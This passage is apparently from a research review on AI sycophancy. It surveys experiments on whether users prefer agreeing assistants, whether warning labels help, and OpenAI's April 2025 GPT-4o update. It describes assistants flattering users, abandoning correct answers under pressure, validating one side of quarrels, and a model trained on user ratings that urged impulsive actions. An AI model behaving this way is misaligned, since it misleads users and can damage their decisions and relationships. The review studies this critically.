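|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in its ability | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in its integrity | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Return intention | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

In the real quarrels, each difference had a *d* of roughly 0.3, about half the size of the effect on perceived rightness. Return intention was 13% higher in the sycophantic group, which implies averages of about 5.3 for that group and 4.7 for the critical one. Even people whose conduct the assistant had condemned were, on average, more inclined to come back than not.

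Participants often described the sycophantic assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Kwang and Swann's work on feedback would predict this.

The sycophantic assistant behaved much like commercial ones, so participants in effect preferred an ordinary assistant to an unusually harsh one. Their ratings therefore do not show that people want more agreement than they already get.

Rathje and colleagues found a similar preference in political conversations. People chose to interact with the sycophantic assistants and enjoyed them more than the challenging ones. Again, the challenging assistants had instructions to question users' beliefs.

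### A choice of three

An experiment needs a neutral assistant to show whether people want affirmation or just want to avoid criticism. In a fifth study, also preregistered, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 people to describe a personal situation and discuss it with three assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. The assistants appeared as Models A, B and C, in random order, and each conversation lasted three turns. Participants then chose the assistant they would most want to keep talking to.

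Participants chose the sycophantic assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected if all three had been equally popular. The published test statistic implies that the other two received about 25% and 20% of the choices. At most a quarter of participants chose the neutral assistant, although it should have been about as popular as the sycophantic one if people had only disliked criticism. The preference did not depend detectably on the topic or on which assistant people tried first.

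People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say that theirs was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice, so some people evidently valued being challenged.

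The neutral assistant, whose replies contained no validating language, may have seemed colder than a tactful person who takes no side. The study did not include a default assistant, which might have been as popular as the sycophantic one. Participants also chose after three turns, before they could find out how any of the advice worked out.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose an assistant's style is unlikely to be enough to reduce sycophancy. Their result supports this for personal advice, since most people would choose the sycophantic style.

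### Four levels of agreement

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested levels of agreement both below and above the default. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions to create four assistants:

- The **objective** assistant judged claims on their merits, pointed out errors and kept its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. It also had instructions to be respectful.
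- The **default** assistant had no special instructions.
- The **mildly sycophantic** assistant affirmed the user's view before gently raising any concerns, and treated an objection as a strong reason to move towards the user's position.
- The **strongly sycophantic** assistant never told users they were wrong, and deferred to them even when their answer conflicted with what it knew.

The researchers first ran automated tests. In one, based on the TruthfulQA question set, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the assistant to accept a different answer. Two groups of people recruited through Prolific then used the assistants. The first group, of 200 people, discussed whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, whether a four-day working week should become standard and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. The second, of 198, got feedback on emails they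 had written. Each person used the same assistant throughout.

| | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated tests** | | | | |
| Validated the user | 50.1% | 78.4% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Cleared both sides of the same quarrel | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| Correct after repeated pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Correct on general knowledge, no pressure | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
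| **Policy discussions** | | | | |
| Respect, compared with default (5-point scale) | −0.78 | 0 | −0.07 | +0.03 |
| Satisfaction, compared with default (5-point scale) | −0.64 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.12 |
| Participant's opinion changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Participant's confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| **Emails** | | | | |
| Average gain in score (0 to 5) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

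The respect and satisfaction figures for the two sycophantic assistants follow by subtraction from the differences that Naveed and Fain report.

Participants felt the objective assistant treated their views less respectfully than the other three did, and they were less satisfied with it. They also trusted its information and reasoning less than the default assistant's, with average ratings of 3.73 and 4.26. Its ratings were still well above the scale's midpoint of 3.

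Making the assistant agree more than it does by default did not detectably increase respect, satisfaction or trust. The default assistant had the highest average satisfaction of the four. But with about 50 people per assistant, the published confidence intervals extend at least a quarter of a point either side of each estimate, so the experiment could have missed a modest preference in either direction.

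Naveed and Fain's "accuracy-approval gap" compares accuracy on one task with approval on another. Participants rated the assistants on policy questions, which had no right answers, and never saw the simulated user talk the assistants out of correct answers. The researchers therefore caution that participants did not knowingly prefer wrong answers.

The objective assistant also differed from the others in tone. Its instructions were to be brief, skip unnecessary praise and point out flaws even when nobody had asked, while the sycophantic assistants were instructed to be warm. Some of its unpopularity may therefore come from its tone rather than its judgments.

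### What the four assistants changed

Participants changed their opinions in about 37% of the policy discussions, and the four assistants did not differ significantly in how often this happened. However, compared with the default assistant, the objective one moved people towards disagreement with the proposal by 0.36 points on a 5-point scale. This may be because an assistant that looks for flaws in arguments raises many objections when the discussion starts from a proposal. The shift does not show whether people's new opinions were better.

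People's confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a 5-point scale, with no significant difference between the assistants. But confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective assistant, compared with 3.6% with the default one. The odds of a fall were about five times as high with the objective assistant, though the confidence interval was wide (1.9 to 13.6). After correction for the number of outcomes, the overall test for differences between the four assistants narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.056), so this result needs to be replicated.

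In the email task, participants complained to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote each draft alone, got feedback from their assistant at least twice and then submitted a final version. Another AI model scored the drafts without information about which assistant had given the feedback.

People who used the objective assistant added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one and 9 for each of the other two, but their final emails scored no better. After adjustment for the first draft, the objective and default groups differed by 0.03 points out of 5 (confidence interval −0.13 to 0.18), so the objective assistant probably gave little advantage in this task.

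A harder task might have shown a difference between the assistants. Nearly two-thirds of participants described their English as advanced, and writing a complaint about the wrong headphones does not require much skill. All four assistants were also told to help people improve their writing, which may have led even the strongly sycophantic one to point out faults.

### When more agreement loses approval

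In the experiment with paid choices, Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants slightly preferred the default assistant to the more sycophantic one. After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. The software put one of these choices into effect for a random 1% of participants, which gave everyone a small reason to answer honestly.

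Participants rated the more sycophantic assistant 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, although this difference was significant only at the lenient 10% level. With about 10,000 conversations, the experiment could detect differences too small to matter much, and the fall in usefulness was about 2% of the average rating. Using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o had a larger effect, raising usefulness ratings by 0.18 points and the share of participants who wanted to use the same chatbot again by more than 5 percentage points.

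The result is therefore better evidence that people do not want extra sycophancy than that they dislike it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have tuned their assistants to about the level of sycophancy users like best. Alternatively, the more sycophantic assistant may have given people fewer of the opposing arguments they might have overlooked, so they learned less from it. Usefulness fell more than enjoyment, which fits this second explanation, but both falls are too small to show which explanation is right.

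Participants in that experiment also seem to have wanted information more than comfort from the assistant. When asked which tasks they would like to discuss with an AI, they favoured complex tasks and tasks with a right answer, and were less interested in moral ones. Validation is less useful to someone asking about a tax calculation than to someone who has fallen out with a friend.

### Compliments and changes of mind

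An assistant that agrees with everything may start to look insincere. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) varied agreement and compliments independently in an experiment where 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with GPT-4o. The assistant first gave a neutral overview of benefits and risks, then asked for the participant's view. One version then argued only for that view, while the other continued to present both sides. Each version was tested with a complimentary tone and a neutral one.

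Participants then rated how authentic the assistant seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Tone | Agreed with the participant | Stayed balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the complimentary assistant seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. The comments suggest why. About 56 people heard both compliments and agreement, and 26 of them expressed scepticism. One compared the assistant to a "yes man". By contrast, a man whose assistant agreed in a neutral tone thought it did so because he "was making good points".

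Sun and Wang conclude that agreement lowers trust when it comes with compliments and raises trust when the tone is neutral. Their evidence is indirect because they did not report a direct comparison of trust between the four groups. They found this pattern in ratings of authenticity, then used a mediation analysis to link authenticity to trust.

Agreement also made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws in what the assistant told them, and this went with greater trust in its competence. On the published figures, this gain in trust was 0.25 points, while the loss from seeming less authentic works out at roughly 0.1 points in the complimentary group. Overall trust in the complimentary, agreeing assistant may therefore not have fallen.

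Participants may also have found the two tones hard to tell apart. They rated the complimentary assistant 4.97 out of 7 for qualities such as warmth and friendliness, and the neutral assistant 4.81.

The quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues offer some support for the idea that agreement seems less honest when the assistant is also very friendly. In study 2a, the sycophantic reply raised trust in the adviser's integrity by 0.61 points when the prose was machine-like, but by almost nothing when it used the voice of a close friend. The confidence interval for this 0.57-point difference runs from just about zero to 1.14 points, and tone did not change the effect of sycophancy on the other ratings. Still, two teams found the same pattern using different topics.

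### Trust after wrong answers

In an experiment by Carro, 100 participants answered three factual questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. Half used standard ChatGPT, and the other half used a version that went along with whatever they already believed, which led it to give wrong answers. Everyone had to consult the assistant about the first question but could ignore it for the other two.

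Carro counted people as trusting the assistant if they consulted it and gave the answer it suggested. For all three questions, 47 of 50 participants did this with standard ChatGPT, compared with 29 of 50 with the sycophantic version. Participants' stated trust in language models also fell after they used the sycophantic version and rose after they used the standard one.

Half of each group learned the correct answers as they went along, so discovering mistakes could explain some of the distrust. But people who never learned the answers were suspicious too. Among those in the sycophantic group, 16 followed the assistant throughout, and 15 of them afterwards called its answers unreliable or inaccurate. Twelve said this was because it tended to agree with them.

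The sycophancy in this experiment was much more obvious than in ordinary products. Some participants blamed the instructions they were given to type in, which told the model to take their beliefs into account. The experiment shows that people can lose trust in an assistant that blatantly repeats their guesses about facts, but not how they respond to subtler agreement about matters of opinion.

### Whether approval levels off

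These results suggest that approval rises with agreement up to about the level of current assistants, then flattens or falls. The evidence for the rise is fairly good. In policy discussions, people preferred the default assistant to the objective one. When the subject was a quarrel, they preferred an assistant that endorsed them about as often as commercial models do over one that condemned them. It is less clear how much of the rise comes from agreement and how much from a kinder tone.

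None of the three studies found that people liked an assistant more when it was more sycophantic than the default. Satisfaction stayed about the same in the policy discussions, and ratings of usefulness and enjoyment fell very slightly in the paid tasks. Trust fell a good deal in Carro's experiment, where the assistant's agreement was extreme and the questions had right answers.

The limits of the rating scale may partly explain why extra sycophancy did not raise ratings. In the policy discussions, users' average satisfaction with the default assistant was already 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for a higher score. This limit cannot explain the results from the paid tasks, where average ratings were about 3.5 and extra sycophancy still did not raise them.

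The sycophantic assistants may also not have been very different from the default one in the policy discussions. In the automated tests, they agreed with users less on political statements than on other subjects. Participants also exchanged only three or four messages with the assistant on each topic, so they had few chances to notice how readily it gave way.

The hypothesis has not been properly tested in personal advice, where people may value affirmation most. The study in which 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant had no default assistant, so it cannot show whether approval was still rising with agreement at the default level. In quarrels, default models already take the user's side so often that instructing them to agree more may make little difference. A better test would let people discuss their own problems with assistants that differ in how much they agree but are equally warm,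 and then choose one for a later conversation.

Agreement also varies between assistants and between topics, so there is no single "current level". An assistant could agree with users about as much as they like best when they discuss plastics, but too much or too little for their liking when they discuss a divorce.

### What ratings say about benefit

A developer who compared the four assistants that Naveed and Fain tested by satisfaction alone would prefer the default assistant to the most accurate one and see little difference between the default and the least accurate. The default scored 0.64 points higher on satisfaction than the objective assistant, although the objective one was correct 22 percentage points more often under pressure. The strongly sycophantic assistant scored only 0.12 points below the default, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although it was correct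 51 percentage points less often.

Users' ratings also didn't match their outcomes in two studies. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, even though they made better repairs with one than with the other. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people rated conversations with the sycophantic assistant as more helpful than those with the neutral one, but ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives.

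Ratings can still be informative when people have a way to judge the answers. In the experiments by Jaquiery and Yeung, few people chose the agreeing adviser once they had learned the right answers. In the paid tasks, participants found the default assistant more useful, and it was, if anything, better at reducing their errors.

People can give an assistant a low rating and still be influenced by it. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment on imagined quarrels, people rated the integrity of a supposed AI 1.09 points lower than that of a supposed person, but both swayed them equally. In Carro's experiment, 15 people followed an assistant on every question and then said that its answers were no good.

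Ratings collected straight after a conversation mostly show how the conversation felt. A developer who wants to know whether the advice helped has to measure its results, such as whether a program runs or whether two friends are speaking again a month later. Checking a program is easy enough, but a friendship may take months to recover or break down.

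## Who is most affected, and whether noticing or being warned protects them

Some people may be much easier to sway than others, which an average over hundreds of participants would hide. Researchers have looked for traits that make people more or less susceptible to a sycophantic assistant, but have found few reliable differences. They have also tested whether it helps to notice the sycophancy or read a warning about it. Warnings seem to work better against an AI that argues with the user than against one that agrees.

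### Traits and habits

Cheng and colleagues report that the effects in their quarrel experiments persisted after they controlled for demographics, personality and familiarity with AI. This is unsurprising, because adjusting for traits is unlikely to remove a real effect from a randomised experiment. To find out who is most affected, researchers have to test whether the effect varies with these traits, for example by checking whether the gap between the sycophantic and critical groups is wider among agreeable people than disagreeable ones.

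In Cheng and colleagues' study 2a, sycophancy raised perceived rightness more among people with positive attitudes to AI. In study 2b, the gap between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic groups was wider among people who saw the adviser as objective, for perceived rightness (interaction coefficient 0.72) and repair intention (−0.52). No trait significantly changed how much sycophancy raised trust, perceived quality or return intention.

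The result for objectivity is hard to interpret because participants could judge the adviser only after reading its reply. A man who already believes he behaved well will probably call the adviser objective if it agrees with him and biased if it condemns him. He rates himself as in the right either way. With enough people like him, high objectivity ratings would go with high perceived rightness in the sycophantic group and with low perceived rightness in the critical group. This would produce the same result even if perceived objectivity influenced no one.

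In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with paid choices, the default assistant drew people away from their first leanings, more so if they used AI at least weekly (*p* = 0.02), perhaps because frequent users are better at getting useful information from an assistant. But this was one of five comparisons based on a survey about participants' AI habits and concerns, and five independent tests would produce at least one *p*-value that low about 10% of the time by chance. The effect did not differ significantly between people who did and did not use AI for personal decisions (*p* = 0.41) or for work (*p* = 0.16).

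Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether people ask for AI advice on the decisions where it polarizes them most. If anything, the default assistant depolarized people more in the tasks where they had wanted to talk to it.

These results may seem to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that sycophancy had more effect on people who like AI. Both could be true if such people are more receptive to whatever an assistant tells them. This receptiveness would help them when the assistant raises points they had missed and harm them when it only approves. Neither team tested this explanation.

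There is less evidence on expertise and experience. False confirmation occurred among pathologists, which suggests that training does not guarantee protection, but this does not show whether novices are worse off. The estimated harm was greater for programming students who used chatbots less often, but that estimate may be based on only nine people.

Loneliness and a need for validation could plausibly affect how strongly sycophancy influences a person, but this is still conjecture. A lonely person may have fewer friends to contradict the assistant, and someone who craves approval may value the assistant's approval more. Self-verification theory suggests an exception, because people who think badly of themselves may find praise hard to believe. To test these ideas, researchers would have to measure each trait before the conversation and compare the effect of sycophancy on people with more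 or less of it.

### Why null results for traits are weak evidence

Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. Their experiments show an average effect among ordinary adults but were too small to show that the effect is similar for everyone.

Suppose an experiment has *N* participants, half of them with a sycophantic assistant, and their answers have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate, is:

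SE of the effect = 2 ÷ √*N*

Now divide the participants into two equal halves, lonely and not lonely. The effect within each half rests on *N*/2 people, so its standard error is 2 ÷ √(*N*/2), and the square of that is 8 ÷ *N*. To test whether loneliness matters, researchers subtract one effect from the other, which adds the squared errors:

SE of the difference between effects = √(8/*N* + 8/*N*) = 4 ÷ √*N*

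The estimated difference in the effect between lonely and other people has twice the standard error of the main effect. If that difference is also half the size of the main effect, it is only a quarter as large relative to its error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the difference as reliably as the main effect takes 16 times (4²) as many people.

The effect on repair intention in real quarrels was about *d* = 0.3. If it were really 0.375 for lonely people and 0.225 for everyone else, an experiment would need about 5,600 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference of 0.15, compared with about 350 to detect the average effect. Study 3, with 800 participants, had only about a one in five chance of detecting such a difference, even before any correction for testing many traits. For perceived rightness, where the main effect was about 0.6,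 it had a slightly better than even chance of detecting a difference of 0.3.

The same calculation is a reason for caution about moderators that do reach significance. In a small experiment, only large estimates can reach significance, so those that do tend to exaggerate the true difference. The results for attitudes to AI and for weekly use both need replication.

### Noticing the agreement

People can easily recognise sycophancy in someone else's conversation. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed an eight-item questionnaire for rating it. Three items measure uncritical agreement, three measure obsequiousness (such as "Showed excessive flattery"), and two measure excitement about the conversation. Raters score each item from 1 to 5.

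In one study, 291 people each read a conversation about a moral or personal matter, in which a chatbot had instructions either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge the user's view. The average rating was 4.09 for the sycophantic chatbot and 2.70 for the challenging one (*d* = 2.32). At that effect size, a randomly chosen rating of the sycophantic chatbot would be higher than one of the challenging chatbot about 95% of the time. In a replication with 295 people and different conversations, the figure was about 87% (*d* = 1.57).

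Readers' ratings of how uncritically the chatbot agreed were unrelated to how much they trusted it (*r* = −0.01 in the first study and 0.02 in the replication). Readers who found it more obsequious trusted it less (*r* = −0.26 and −0.34), while those who found it more excited trusted it more (*r* = 0.24 and 0.25). An assistant that agrees without fawning may therefore lose little trust even when people notice the agreement.

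Rehani and colleagues also used three AI models to rate all 838 conversations in the collection on the scale. The models' ratings separated the two chatbots even more sharply, with *d* between 4.5 and 5.1. GPT-4's ratings of excitement differed by 2.16 points between the chatbots, while those from the first group of human readers differed by 0.42. Researchers often use AI models to grade sycophancy, and these grades may show differences that users barely notice.

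People who took part in a conversation judged it differently. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues report that participants viewed sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and challenging ones as highly biased. Rathje also supplied the conversations for Rehani and colleagues' main studies, so the two teams probably studied similar chatbots.

The results are compatible because the questions were different. A woman who supports gun control can notice that the assistant agreed with her and conclude that it agreed because she is right. She would then score it high on agreement and low on bias. Rehani and colleagues' readers also had no stake in the argument, and their task was easy because one chatbot agreed with the user and the other objected. The students in the programming experiment used two helpful chatbots that differed more subtly, and half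 of them noticed no difference. To measure how much involvement in a conversation keeps people from noticing sycophancy, researchers could have participants rate their own conversations and strangers rate the same transcripts.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) suggests that people can also distinguish support from flattery. About 1,000 participants read descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, each with an AI reply that was critical, neutral, mildly supportive, strongly approving or effusive. They answered questions such as whether the assistant was only telling them what they wanted to hear. Perceived sycophancy rose across the five levels, with an especially clear jump from mild support to strong approval. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and fell once the approval became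 strong.

The fall in trust, however, seemed somewhat smaller in some personal conflicts, and in conflicts about a personal relationship, effusive replies seemed warmer than strongly approving ones. People may therefore be most forgiving of flattery when they are upset with someone close to them. But the conflicts were not the participants' own, and reading a series of constructed replies made the differences easier to spot.

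Some users notice sycophancy outside experiments. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT and found serious concerns about sycophancy in about 9% of them. Some people lost motivation when they realised their confidence in their work rested on flattery, while others valued the validation as emotional support. People who never notice sycophancy have no reason to post about it, so these discussions cannot be used to estimate how many users notice it.

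Being wary in general may not help much either. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who named sycophancy or flattery as a major drawback of AI responded to the default assistant much like everyone else (*p* = 0.89 and 0.91). But the assistant improved choices on average, so they had little to protect themselves from.

### Labels above the chat

In June 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues published a direct test of warnings. They recruited 2,800 people through Prolific and analysed 2,610. As in study 3 by Cheng and colleagues, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a sycophantic assistant. The groups differed only in the banner above the chat, which stayed there throughout:

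- One group saw no banner.
- The basic label read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy label said that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The impact label added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The basic label had no detectable effect on any measure. Participants presumably already knew they were talking to a chatbot. The result fits the quarrel experiment, in which advice swayed people equally whether it supposedly came from a human or an AI. Labels on other AI content have had similarly limited effects. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment on over 1,500 Americans in which such labels did not make messages about public policy less persuasive, although most participants believed the labels. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy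 of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports that people thought labelled content was less accurate, but that the labels had few wider effects.

The two explicit labels did change what people thought of the assistant. Compared with no label, both lowered trust in its integrity (*d* = −0.18 for the sycophancy label and −0.16 for the impact label), trust in its ability (−0.11 for both), perceived objectivity (−0.11 for both) and intention to use it again (−0.15 and −0.11). The impact label also lowered the perceived quality of the replies (−0.14). Neither label made people feel less understood, validated or cared for.

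These changes are small, and some are barely statistically significant. The published *p*-values are also puzzling, because both labels lowered trust in the assistant's ability by 0.11 in groups of about the same size, but *p* is 0.049 for one label and 0.011 for the other. An effect of 0.11 in groups of about 650 should give a *p*-value near 0.05.

The labels had no statistically significant effect on how people judged the quarrel. A helpful label would lower perceived rightness and raise repair intention. The table's two right-hand columns give the largest improvement within each 95% confidence interval.

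| Label | Perceived rightness, *d* | Repair intention, *d* | Largest improvement, rightness | Largest improvement, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Sycophancy | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Impact | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance to conclude that a label makes no meaningful difference only if the largest improvement in the interval was below 0.15. Two of the six comparisons meet this criterion, both for repair intention. Three miss it, and the basic label's effect on rightness is at the limit. The experiment therefore did not find a benefit, but by this criterion it did not rule out a small one.

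Averaging the results for the two explicit labels gives a reduction in perceived rightness of about 0.09, with an interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.18, and an increase in repair intention of about 0.03, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.12. So an explicit label might make people slightly less sure that they were in the right, but it probably does little to make them more willing to apologise. These averages are only a rough guide, because Ibrahim and colleagues did not plan this calculation.

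The paper describes its results as a gap between how people perceive an AI and how far it influences them. That gap may not exist for perceived rightness. The impact label changed perceived objectivity by 0.11 and perceived rightness by 0.09, and although only the first change was significant, the two are almost the same size. The evidence for a gap is stronger for repair intention, because trust in the assistant's integrity fell while willingness to make amends hardly changed.

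### The missing comparison

Every participant in the label experiment used a sycophantic assistant, so it is unclear how much influence the labels could have removed. In real quarrels, Cheng and colleagues found that perceived rightness was about 0.6 higher with a sycophantic assistant than with a critical one. A label that halved this difference would have lowered perceived rightness by 0.3, which the intervals rule out. But part of the difference probably came from the critical assistant. If sycophancy raises perceived rightness by only 0.3 compared with a neutral assistant, a label that halved the effect would lower it by 0.15, a change the experiment could have missed.

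The missing group also matters for trust. Ibrahim and colleagues write that the explicit labels offset the extra trust that sycophancy creates, but to show this they would have needed to compare trust in the labelled assistant with trust in a non-sycophantic one. The labels might also lower trust in an honest assistant, and people might then ignore good advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why warning labels might fail. People may weigh the warning when they evaluate the assistant, while sycophancy works through the feeling of being understood, which the labels left unchanged. This resembles the older finding that flattery can work on people who know it is insincere. People may also accept that a chatbot misleads others but doubt that it misleads them. A short warning may also make them wrongly feel that they understand how the system works, and so rely on it more.

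A label about sycophancy may also fail to protect users simply because the assistant gives reasons as well as approval, and a reason can be convincing whoever offers it. If the assistant tells a woman that she had already warned her sister twice, she remembers that this is true, and the label does not change that. She also does not learn from the label what the assistant has left out, such as how her warnings sounded to her sister.

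Ibrahim and colleagues note that recent legislative proposals have focused on telling users that a chatbot is AI. They cite California's Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots, and New York's Senate Bill S9051B, on features of AI companions considered unsafe for minors. Their experiment gives little reason to expect that such a notice would reduce sycophancy's influence. However, most of their participants were between 25 and 44 and had one conversation with a general assistant. A child who has talked to a companion chatbot for months may respond differently to a reminder that it is not a person.

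### Warnings about an AI that argues back

A brief warning worked better in two studies where the AI mostly argued against the user. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports these preregistered studies, which had 3,208 American participants. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in one study and one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5 in the other. The AI had instructions to argue against the participant's position, or in a random direction if the participant was near the middle.

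Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. Across both studies, the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 59%). In the second study, some participants also learned which way the AI would argue, but this gave no detectable extra protection.

The figure of one-half depends on how the topics are averaged. Orchinik and Rand got it by calculating the percentage reduction for each topic and combining the percentages. When they combined the changes in points instead, the reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an average opinion shift of 8.4 points in the groups without a warning. Both calculations give good evidence that the warning helped, but the size of the effect is less certain.

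Orchinik and Rand's warning weakened the AI's influence without significantly reducing trust in generative AI. Ibrahim and colleagues' labels had the opposite pattern, reducing trust in the assistant but not clearly weakening its influence. However, the first study measured trust in generative AI in general, while the second measured trust in the chatbot that participants had just used.

A likely explanation is that people already want to resist someone who tells them they are wrong, and a warning gives them a reason to. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on perceived political bias fits this explanation, because ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had heard that it was biased against their party. But when an assistant agrees with a user, she has nothing to resist, and to take the warning seriously she must doubt her own opinion as well as the assistant.

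The experiments differ in other ways that could explain the contrast. Orchinik and Rand's warning was longer and more alarming, and participants read it before the conversation rather than in a banner. Their participants discussed politics rather than their own behaviour. They also gave their opinions both before and after the conversation, while Ibrahim and colleagues measured perceived rightness only afterwards, which makes small changes harder to detect. A fairer comparison would give the same warning, on the same topic, to people whose assistant agrees with them and people whose assistant argues against them.

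Marvel and Ju (2026) come closer to that test in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*. Ibrahim and colleagues report that Marvel and Ju found warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophancy tends to cause in political discussions. If so, the topic alone does not explain why Orchinik and Rand's warning worked.

### Lessons and inoculation

In psychology, inoculation means showing people a weakened example of a misleading argument and explaining the trick, so that they recognise it later. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AI literacy programmes could use it against sycophancy. In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) proposes a course on AI built around eight learning outcomes, but the paper includes no experiment testing whether students would resist a sycophantic assistant afterwards.

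A short lesson may not be enough to protect users. Puppart and Aru (2025), cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, found that a brief AI literacy intervention did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. Their result concerns wrong advice in general, which people can follow even when the AI hasn't agreed with them first. A lesson on sycophancy would also have to teach people to be suspicious of replies that sound right to them.

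Warnings could also be more specific. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes software that monitors a conversation for manipulative turns and alerts the user to them. If a user were discussing a quarrel, a similar tool for sycophancy might point out that the assistant has not mentioned the other person's view. This would address Ibrahim and colleagues' concern that a general warning does not feel personally relevant, but the tool would first have to detect unwarranted agreement, which is difficult with only one side's account.

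Teaching people to write better prompts avoids some of these problems because it changes the reply instead of asking users to discount it. Dubois and colleagues found that asking a question instead of stating a view helps, but the prompting lesson in the survival-ranking experiment did not significantly improve people's final rankings. People who feel sure of themselves after a quarrel may also be the least likely to phrase their prompt as a question.

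## Evidence from assistants in public use

In the experiments, researchers chose the assistant and often the topic, and most participants used it for only a few minutes. In everyday life, people take whatever is troubling them to an assistant and may keep talking to it for months. Records of this use can show what assistants tell people and sometimes how often. They are weaker evidence of how the replies affect people, because users were not randomly assigned to a sycophantic assistant.

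### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with a new version. Users soon complained that it praised almost any idea and, according to VentureBeat (2025), supported delusions and destructive plans. By 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

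OpenAI first explained what had gone wrong in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), where it wrote that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and that the model's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It gave a fuller explanation three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals. The April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used memory and trained it on more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because people sometimes favour agreeable replies.

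This somewhat supports the usual explanation of sycophancy, which Yang and colleagues had doubted after testing small open models. However, OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a test of the new signal alone.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked to the model felt that it was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because the users in the A/B test liked it, and later said this decision was "the wrong call".

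The A/B test does not necessarily contradict the experiments in which people did not prefer extra sycophancy to an assistant's default behaviour. The users may have liked something else about the update, and OpenAI gave no figures for how much they preferred it. People who enjoy compliments in their first conversation may also be tired of them by the tenth. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

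Neither account measures the update's effect on users. OpenAI wrote that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which describes the model's replies but not what people did after reading them. Companies usually assign users to A/B tests at random, so OpenAI may have had much of what it needed for a good experiment on this question, but the measures it described were of approval and use. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to hold back a model that behaves badly even if users like it.

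### Claude conversations that could mislead people

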